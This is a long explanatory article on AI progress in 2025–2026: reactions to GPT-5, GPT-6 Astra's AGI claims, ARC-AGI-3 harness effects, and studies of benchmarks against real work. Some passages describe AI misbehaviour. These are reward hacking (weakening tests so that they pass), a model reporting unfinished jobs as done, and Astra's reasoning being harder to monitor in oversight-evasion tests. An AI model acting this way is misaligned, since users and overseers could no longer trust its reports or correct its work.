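Within two weeks of the launch, the debate had widened from whether GPT-5 was disappointing to whether AI had stopped improving. The computer scientist Cal Newport put the argument most clearly in the New Yorker, and summarized it in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 improved so much because OpenAI pretrained larger models on more text, but that this approach began to bring smaller returns some time after GPT-4. The companies then turned to refining finished models with further training for particular kinds of task. Newport compares pretraining to building a car and the later training to souping it up. On this view, the reasoning models raised scores on chosen benchmarks without the broad gains in usefulness that people remembered, and AI might be "basically as good as it's going to be for a while".

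The reports about Orion and OpenAI's later loss figures support the first half of this argument, which was sound. But the comparison to souping up a car understated how much models could improve without more pretraining. GPT-4o and o3 were almost equal in pretraining, yet METR first estimated GPT-4o's time horizon at 9 minutes and o3's at 94.

Marcus, who had predicted disappointment for years, called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". In *OpenAI's Waterloo?*, he noted with some satisfaction that the world had realized how far Altman had overpromised, and that people now treated Marcus himself as a hero instead of a villain. He made a better point to Newport, which fairly challenged the people quoting benchmark scores. Whatever the scores showed, he said, he didn't hear many companies saying their 2025 models were much more useful than those of 2024.

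The Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", in an article that thezvi quotes at length. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, told the paper that people had expected GPT-5 to bring "something totally new" and hadn't got it. Marcus called GPT-5 the central icon of the attempt to reach AGI by scaling, and said the attempt had failed. Kapoor's group at Princeton tested GPT-5 and found it consistently in the middle of the field, though cheap and quick. He concluded that AI companies were accepting that they were "building infrastructure for products". The Princeton tests were the article's best evidence because they were independent.

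The paper also quoted Altman as saying that chatbots like ChatGPT were "not going to get much better", though he said in the same remarks that AI models were still improving rapidly. The two statements are consistent if he meant that casual conversation had little room left to improve. A model that already gives a good pancake recipe can't give a much better one, and someone who asks it for recipes will not notice that it has become better at proofs.

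### The replies

Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI had botched the release and overhyped the model, and that the step from o3 was much smaller than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He compared the reaction to the panic in January 2025 over r1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which people had taken as a sign that China had caught up. In his view, r1 was a good but ordinary model that had looked extraordinary because of its timing, its polished app and a misleading story about its cost, and similar circumstances were now working against OpenAI. GPT-5 arrived after o1 and o3 had made its advances less surprising, many people tried the weaker version, and the name raised expectations of a jump that a model built with that much computing power could not have been meant to deliver.

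Dean Ball, who had just left a post as an AI adviser in the White House, argued that the leading models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. His comparison ended with o3, which came out before GPT-5, so GPT-5's performance probably doesn't affect it. The size of the improvement is a matter of judgement, though. On METR's time horizon measure, the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was larger, but it took almost three years, compared with one year for the improvement Ball described. Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator, made the point more simply, saying that o3 should have been called GPT-5.

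Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, had a different explanation for why observers disagreed. He argued that models of a given speed and price improve steadily, but the best model at any price improves faster, and a company's unreleased models are better still. People who compared one free chatbot with the next therefore saw slower progress than people who compared the most expensive systems. Altman made a similar point at the dinner, telling reporters that OpenAI had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. Nobody outside the company could check this at the time. The Financial Times at first quoted only Brundage's diplomatic opening, that people would naturally focus more on applications than on AGI, and left out his next sentence, which said the technology was still advancing very rapidly. It later restored the full quotation.

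Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* called the story that AI had hit a wall "a potent example of expectations shaping reality". It said GPT-4 had seemed so impressive because its predecessor was good for little more than proving a concept, while companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley could build GPT-4 into their products. After that, better models could only do more reliably what people were already using GPT-4 for.

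Altman defended GPT-5 to WIRED in the autumn. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Defends GPT-5*, he said that early criticism had focused on technical hiccups and missed what the model was for, and that GPT-5 was already helping scientists in physics, biology and mathematics. The evidence for this was still thin, and Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, weakened the case in October by announcing that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, pointed out that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers he had not known about. The literature search was useful, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself, and Weil deleted his post.

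### Opinion in Washington

Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy, wrote that people in Washington who barely used AI were asking him what would happen "now that GPT-5 is a failure". Their employers' rules kept some of them from using the newest models at work, so they had little to judge by except the headlines. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, posted that the predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong and that the leading models were clustering around similar scores. According to analysts cited by the Financial Times, Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and was now trying to ensure that American chips and models dominated the world market.

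Mowshowitz feared that this would lead to very poor decisions, above all on selling advanced chips to China. But he did not think GPT-5 had caused the policy, which predated the model. The administration had agreed in May 2025 to supply chips to the United Arab Emirates, and in July had decided to let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Sacks had been making the same argument since he took office. Officials who already favoured exports could now conveniently cite GPT-5 in support.

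Later events support him. In December 2025, when few people still thought that AI had stalled, Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much more powerful chip. If disappointment had been driving the policy, the recovery should have slowed it. There is also little evidence that opinion changed at all. It consists of the impressions of a few people and a newspaper's unnamed analysts, and nobody surveyed officials before and after the launch.

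### Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5 and the coding agents

In August the forecaster Daniel Eth had guessed that when another laboratory released something better than GPT-5, people would stop saying AI had hit a wall and start saying OpenAI had lost its lead. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and people said roughly that. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, wrote that the jump from the previous version was as big as any Google had seen, credited better pretraining and better training afterwards, and saw "no walls in sight". He was advertising his own product, but the model did lead most of the usual benchmarks. Two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI and postponed other projects to improve ChatGPT.

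Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. METR first estimated its time horizon at about twice GPT-5's, and the revised estimates put it at 1.5 times GPT-5's. The margins of error overlap, so this comparison alone proves little. The ARC puzzles give clearer evidence of progress. On ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-5 had scored 9.9% in August, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle. A small company called Poetiq reached 54% by building a harness around Gemini 3 Pro, at about $30 a puzzle. According to The Decoder, Poetiq's system has the model write a program to solve each puzzle, runs the program, checks the result, corrects errors and combines several independent attempts. Some of the gain since August therefore came from better harnesses, and Poetiq had tuned this one to the puzzles.

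Programmers changed their minds faster than anyone else. A coding agent is a harness that lets a model read a project's files, edit them, run the tests and try again until they pass, usually without asking for help at each step. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had existed for most of 2025, and many experienced engineers thought little of them. In October Andrej Karpathy said in an interview that agents did not really work yet and that making them work would take about a decade. In January 2026 he wrote that in November he had been writing about 80% of his code by hand, with some automatic completion, and that by December agents were writing 80% of it. He called it the biggest change to his way of working in some twenty years of programming. Karpathy had no stake in either company and was reversing an opinion he had stated publicly three months before, which makes his account more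 credible than a vendor's. But it is one very skilled programmer's report of his own habits, and it does not measure how much more work got done.

Newport's suggestion that AI might not improve much for a while held up for about three months. METR's figures never showed a pause. Its revised estimates have time horizons doubling every 89 days since the start of 2024, less than half the long-run average doubling time, and GPT-5 came out in the middle of that period. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

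The narrower claim, that pretraining had stopped producing the gains it once did, was true of OpenAI's models until early 2026, when their loss began to fall several times faster. Kapoor was right that the companies were becoming sellers of products, but they had not stopped improving the models, and by the winter the most successful product was one that depended on better models. Marcus was right that Altman had promised too much. GPT-5 was not a PhD-level expert in anything, and nobody at OpenAI has since produced evidence that it was. But the people who concluded from this that AI had stalled were comparing GPT-5 with Altman's description of it, when they should have compared it with GPT-4.

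## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI had arrived, 2026

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, thirteen months after GPT-5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." He called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

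Brockman was much more hesitant in the rest of his remarks, and left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report by The New Stack in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He predicted that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which he gave before the launch, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment everybody would agree on, but it hadn't worked out that way at all.

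Brockman offered an opinion and a guess about how things would look in hindsight. But he also chose the slogan, and he probably expected headlines to use it.

Two days before the briefing, Altman had played down the term AGI on the first episode of a podcast from the technology newsletter Sources, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes him from it as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He saw no significance in declaring it. He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close, and that many people would look at current models and conclude it had arrived. He and Brockman largely agreed that the term was vague and that current models might deserve it, but they differed on whether to use it at a launch.

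Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the term still had meaning for a company that had to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI was then worth more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. That motive helps to explain the timing of the claim but doesn't make it false. Jensen Huang, who also wrote that AGI had arrived, runs Nvidia, which sells chips to OpenAI.

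Walsh offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticized the definitions of AGI. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools.

The evidence was weakest under the charter's definition, which is based on economically valuable work and is easier to test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* reported that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ran a benchmark weighted by economic value, and Astra scored about 80 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the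 model*. The benchmark uses a scale like LMArena's, on which an 80-point gap means that judges would prefer the older model's work about 61% of the time.

### What ARC-AGI-3 asks of a player

Brockman relied heavily on another number, a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of 135 small games that ARC Prize designed by hand. The player, human or AI, sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan. Later levels of each game add new rules to the earlier ones.

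ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows how this went wrong for the best models of early 2026. In one game, the player must copy a small target picture by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint. Claude Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one control turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two findings, and scored 0%. In another game, it cleared the first level in 37 moves although it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets. Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the whole benchmark, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%.

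ARC Prize scores a model on how many moves it makes as well as on whether it finishes a game. To set the baseline for each level, it had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of moves among those who finished. A model that finishes only after many unnecessary moves gets little credit. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average human tester would score only 48%.

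### Why one model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses that handled the model's memory differently, and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. After GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark in July, OpenAI's engineers investigated and reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. It also lost past moves because the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The largest grids, 64 by 64 cells, take 4,096 characters each, so the record has room for about 42 full screens, while a game can take hundreds of moves.

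The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses two features of OpenAI's own software. One keeps the private reasoning from move to move. The other, compaction, has the model summarise a conversation that has grown too long and carry on from the summary. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at each setting for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
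|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the memory features on but mattered a great deal without them, presumably because the model then had to reconstruct its understanding of the game at every move. The top row is the most surprising. If "none" really means no private reasoning, there was no private reasoning to keep, so the jump from 35.2% to 96.7% must have come mostly from how the harness kept the history of the game. The 99.9% run with memory also cost less than the 62.7% run without it ($18,817 versus $26,098).

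ARC Prize defends both tests. The standard harness puts every company's model under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The second harness measures how well the model plays with the memory its maker designed for it. I find it hard to call either score wrong, but the second is closer to how ARC Prize tested people, because the human players could remember their thoughts between moves.

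Customers could also buy the system that produced the result. OpenAI documents its memory features, and any developer can switch them on, whereas the public never got the December 2024 version of o3 or the Llama 4 variant that did well on LMArena.

### The comparison that travelled

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's score of 99.9% in a table beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a footnote, Astra had used OpenAI's own harness. Sol had used the standard one, so part of the gap was due to the harness. The Next Web admitted that its launch coverage had repeated both numbers without the caveat.

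In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, an eightfold gain instead of nearly thirteenfold. Nobody has published Sol's score on the hidden games with the memory features on. OpenAI found that these features raised Sol's score on the 25 public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If they raised it by the same proportion on the hidden games, Sol would have scored about 22%, and Astra's gain would be between four and five times. Astra did far better than Sol in all of these comparisons, so OpenAI did not need to use the most flattering one.

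The ARC-AGI-3 score also changed between the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists and the published post. The draft gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, while the post used the better result at high effort. Fortune saw scores change after publication, including Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, found that OpenAI's safety document didn't even give the number of questions in that test.

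Brockman posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated". That was true with OpenAI's memory features, but in the standard harness Astra was still 37 points short of a full score, so the benchmark could still measure differences between models. A better harness also helped Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in the standard harness and cleared every level in one that Nvidia built, The Next Web reported.

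### A step change, according to ARC Prize

Astra's efficiency impressed ARC Prize. With the memory features on, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize had predicted that people would stay more efficient than AI, which might solve a game but only after far more trial and error. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

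The recordings of the games also showed that Astra planned series of moves in a compact notation it had invented, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote tools for a maze game, starting with a program to find routes and adding others for combat and for moving guards.

ARC Prize called this a "step-function change" in what the leading models can do, but declined to call it AGI. The benchmark's games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, while much of life is open-ended. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this time the standard did not change after a machine had met it. The organisation is working on its next benchmark.

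### Second place and first place

On launch day, Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, tying GPT-5.6 Sol and trailing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 5 points. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 also scored higher. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, and a task at maximum effort cost 75% more. Epoch AI, however, gave Astra 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, then the record.

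Both can be right, because a composite depends on what goes into it. Three results from OpenAI's own table are enough to show this:

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions, with tools) | 57.2% | 65.0% |

If the three count equally, Astra leads by about 4.7 points. If the last one counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, Fable leads by 0.3. Artificial Analysis found that Astra had improved on Sol in some areas and got worse in others, including banking support and long documents. Its false answers on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%. Buyers could reasonably have disagreed about whether Astra was an advance, depending on whether they needed it for mathematics or banking support.

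In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) was kinder to the model than he had been to GPT-5 and accepted that it looked like a real advance. He was delighted that it built explicit symbolic models of the ARC-AGI-3 games, since he had argued for years that AI would need such models. But he did not think success on the benchmark proved AGI, and he said the key question was how robust the new ability was. He also complained that enthusiasts had got early access and sceptics had not, and he predicted that the excitement would cool.

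### Effort without more output

Enthusiasm cooled among programmers, though few of them thought Astra was a weak model. Ronacher (2026) had little to say against it in *Astra for Coding*, but he subtitled the essay "Why Are We Doing This Again?" and compared AI engineering to *neijuan*, a Chinese word for increasingly intense effort that produces nothing extra. Another developer, jmduke, described giving Astra several real problems in *its just a model*. It handled them well, and where it failed, it mostly lacked information or permission to act. He had gone through the same wonder and disillusion with Fable.

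By October the trend had a headline, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. Prices make it easy to see why. The figures below come from 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), which took them from Artificial Analysis in November:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | $26.54 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | about $4 |
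| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 |

The first 57 points cost a dollar, the next five cost three dollars more, and the last three cost over $22. Someone trying to settle an open question in physics may gladly pay for those last three points. For a routine change to a website, the cheapest of the three models will often do, and a programmer who runs hundreds of such jobs a week will notice the bill. Fable also scores 62 at a slightly lower setting, so this comparison makes it look worse than it needs to. Preferring the cheaper model doesn't show that the expensive one disappointed, since the cheaper one may have become good enough.

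### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI responded to concerns about price with GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026. Its tokens were 20% cheaper than its predecessor's, and OpenAI said each task cost less than a third as much. The model roughly tied Fable 5.2's new record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

Many early testers strongly disliked the model. Eight minutes after the release, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable. Theo Browne, a programmer with a large following, called it the worst model release in OpenAI's history, according to 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批"史上最差"，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026). Browne tested it on a project to rewrite TypeScript, a widely used programming language, in Rust, on which he had spent more than $300,000 in tokens over time. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*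 that the project ran worse after the new model had worked on it for days. But Browne also praised the model for catching problems that others missed, for its 3D work and for much better code.

Testers told Keverenge that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned jobs early, and wrote summaries that were needlessly hard to follow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes it as having "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He writes that it can solve extremely hard problems and still fail to understand what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user needs. Researchers call this reward hacking. For instance, a model that has learned to make tests pass might weaken a test instead of fixing the program. Its report that all tests pass would then be true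 but wouldn't show that the program works.

Ethan Mollick, usually patient with new models, found the new Astra unstable and odd, and called it OpenAI's first leading model since GPT-4.5 to bring no obvious progress. That is hard to accept as a judgment of its ability. The Epoch record had been rising by about 14 points a year, or about 3 points over the ten weeks between the two Astras, and the new one gained about 5. But Mollick was describing what the model was like to use, and many users agreed with him.

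Thibault Sottiaux, who speaks for OpenAI on its coding tools, responded that the company had changed the model substantially in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed this. That may explain some of the first reviews, but not Mowshowitz's, which appeared ten days after the release and still found feedback mostly negative. Altman was franker, writing that the models were very smart but that OpenAI had more work to do on making them "nice to work with", and would give that priority.

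A few people defended the model. 爱范儿's *GPT-6.2 Astra 刚发布即遭大量差评，实测后我觉得它有点冤* (2026) called the criticism somewhat unfair and added that the smartest model is not necessarily the easiest to use. Also in its favor, the new model scored 37.6% for alignment on the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting in healthcare and insurance tasks. Mowshowitz was unpersuaded and took the result as a sign that such metrics poorly match what people mean by alignment.

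### The proofs

In the same months, AI settled some of the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI had announced in August that Astra had solved ten conjectures, and it followed on launch day with two results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie no more than 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this bound to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186.

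Far bigger results followed:

- **Navier–Stokes, September.** OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work, as Live Science reported. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that needs no outside force.
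- **VP ≠ VNP, November.** This is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on the same day, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts on his blog. They show that a certain formula on tables of numbers, the permanent, can't be computed with any reasonable number of additions and multiplications.
- **The Riemann hypothesis, November.** This conjecture of 1859 governs how regularly the prime numbers are spread, and its proof, too, came with the help of AI.

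These results make parts of the sceptics' case from August look dated. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, Marcus printed objections by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Davis compared the ten conjectures with the problems David Hilbert set in 1900 and found them far below that standard. He was right about the ten, but the Riemann hypothesis, which is on Hilbert's list, was settled within four months. Davis also asked how many conjectures OpenAI had tried before it got its ten. That question still matters for judging how reliable a system is, but not for judging whether a finished proof is correct.

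Marcus's main argument has held up better. He called it a fallacy to assume that a machine that succeeds at one kind of thinking will soon succeed at every other kind. He argued that mathematics offers checkable answers and endless practice problems, while military strategy offers neither. A week after the first reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra, its maker clearly had machines that could do profound mathematics, but people were still complaining that Astra misunderstood their requests.

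### What kind of letdown this was

People were disappointed with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 largely because they had expected a bigger jump in ability. Critics of GPT-6.2 Astra granted its ability but faulted its judgement and manner. Some of their complaints are matters of taste, like those of the people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, but complaints about hidden failures are not.

Suppose a programmer delegates ten jobs that would each take her an hour. One model completes nine but reports all ten as done. She has to check every job, at 15 minutes each, and redo the one that failed, which takes 210 minutes in total. A weaker model completes eight and reliably reports which two it couldn't do, so she spends only 120 minutes redoing those. She would be right to prefer the weaker model, even though it would score lower on any benchmark that counts finished jobs.

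In mathematics, a proof checker can verify a proof with very little effort. Thousands of agents can fail or produce confident nonsense, as long as one of them writes a proof that passes. Programmers have no comparable way to check whether a change does what they intended, so habits that barely matter in a search for a proof can ruin a week's work on a software project. A model can therefore set records in mathematics and disappoint in programming without anyone having misjudged it.

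Checking may also be getting harder. In September OpenAI reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the model to evade oversight, partly because Astra solves problems with fewer written steps. The company called the decline serious. Mowshowitz had a similar worry about the November model. He said laboratories are starting to hand AI research to systems like it, and that being brilliant at satisfying a grader but poor at guessing what people intended is "a nightmare combination" for that work.

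## Benchmark scores compared with results in real work

The programmers who disliked GPT-6.2 Astra were describing their own experience, which is hard to compare with a benchmark record. A few research groups have measured the difference between benchmark scores and results in real work more directly. Some had people do their ordinary work with and without AI, and others showed AI's output to the people whose approval it would have needed.

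### METR's trial with experienced programmers

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed real jobs, mostly bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether AI was allowed for that job. There were 246 jobs of about two hours each. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

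The table converts the results to a job that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Who estimated | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 62 |
| The programmers, beforehand | 76 |
| The programmers, afterwards | 80 |
| METR's measurement | 119 |

AI made the work 19% slower, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. After months of using the tools, the programmers still believed they had worked faster. Their forecasts for individual jobs tracked the real times fairly well (a correlation of about 0.6), so they misjudged only AI's effect on those times. That finding may remain relevant longer than the 19% figure, because so many claims about AI at work rely on people's own impressions of how much it helped them.

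Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the programmers' excessive optimism, the AI's unreliability and its lack of unwritten knowledge about the project. The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well.

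The study had only sixteen participants, and METR chose conditions in which an AI assistant has little to add, with experts working on old code to strict standards. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might greatly speed up work on new or unfamiliar projects. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the others. Some found working with AI less tiring and may have accepted slightly slower work in return.

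### Why the experiment could not be repeated

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who did more than 800 tasks. By then many of them were using coding agents. In February METR (2026) published the raw results and told readers not to rely on them. The returning programmers were 18% faster with AI (range 38% faster to 9% slower) and the new ones were 4% faster (range 15% faster to 9% slower), so both ranges include no effect.

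The study was hard to run because people no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they would hate to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten jobs that would each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 4 of the 20 hours, or 20%. If she leaves those four jobs out of the experiment, the measured saving will be zero.

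METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away whatever they thought of AI. And an agent can work while its user does something else, so it is unclear how many hours to count. METR thinks programmers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster.

The refusals show that people valued AI, but they do not prove that it had become useful, because the programmers in the first trial had also valued it while it slowed them down. METR has since published a survey, in May, that asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their output had become (METR, 2026). METR's researchers describe such surveys as flawed because respondents struggle with complicated questions about quantities.

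### Code that passes the tests

For most of 2024 and 2025, AI companies advertised their models' coding ability with scores on SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. The model gets the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. The project's own automated tests then check whether the change works. A score of 60% seems to mean that AI can fix 60% of the bugs people report.

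To check this, METR (2026) hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, from three of the twelve projects in March. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, mixed with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time got an adjusted score of 50%.

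Even after that adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. The models' scores fell by 24 percentage points on average. Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, and some did not fix the bug, even though they had passed the tests for it.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally read the maintainer's objections and try again. But it also favored them, because the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would usually have demanded. METR concluded that the benchmark score overstated how much acceptable work the models did unaided, not that they were incapable of it. The maintainers' scores also rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, but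 when METR counts only the models that set records, the difference falls to about 4 points a year, too little to distinguish from chance.

The study covers models up to late 2025. It also helps to explain the first trial, in which the leading models of early 2025 slowed METR's programmers down even though those models were solving 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

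In February 2026 OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, announced that the benchmark no longer measured progress among the best models. The company had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that the tests for at least 59% of these, or about 82 problems, rejected correct solutions. A model that fixed every bug properly could therefore have scored around 84%, and the leading models already scored about 81%.

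As OpenAI explains, the faults arose because programmers write such tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion that the model never sees. If the original programmer gave a new function a certain name, for example, the test may require that name, and an equally good fix that uses another will fail. METR's own check had found a correct solution wrongly rejected in only one of 27 cases, but that sample was small, and OpenAI had looked where faulty tests were most likely.

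OpenAI also found that the leading models had seen some of the problems in training and could reproduce the original fixes. The benchmark therefore passed some code that maintainers would reject, failed some code that worked, and gave credit for memorized fixes.

A successor benchmark, FrontierCode 2.0, grades an AI's change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it. The coding company Cognition released it in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model in November. Both companies have an interest in how the benchmark looks, since Anthropic chose the comparison and Cognition sells coding agents. The score can't be compared with METR's because the tasks differ. Still, because the best model fails about half the time, the benchmark can be used to distinguish between good models, which was no longer possible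 with SWE-bench Verified.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 were designed to measure AI performance on paid work beyond programming, and they produced very different results. OpenAI's GDPval measures how often experts rate an AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. At its launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professionals on just under half the tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%.

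*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. At launch the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. By February 2026 the best score was 4%, and by the middle of the year it was still below 5%, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two with a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor:

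| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting, law | Design, video, 3D models, audio |
| Where tasks came from | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them and made them hard for AI | Past jobs on the freelance site Upwork |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
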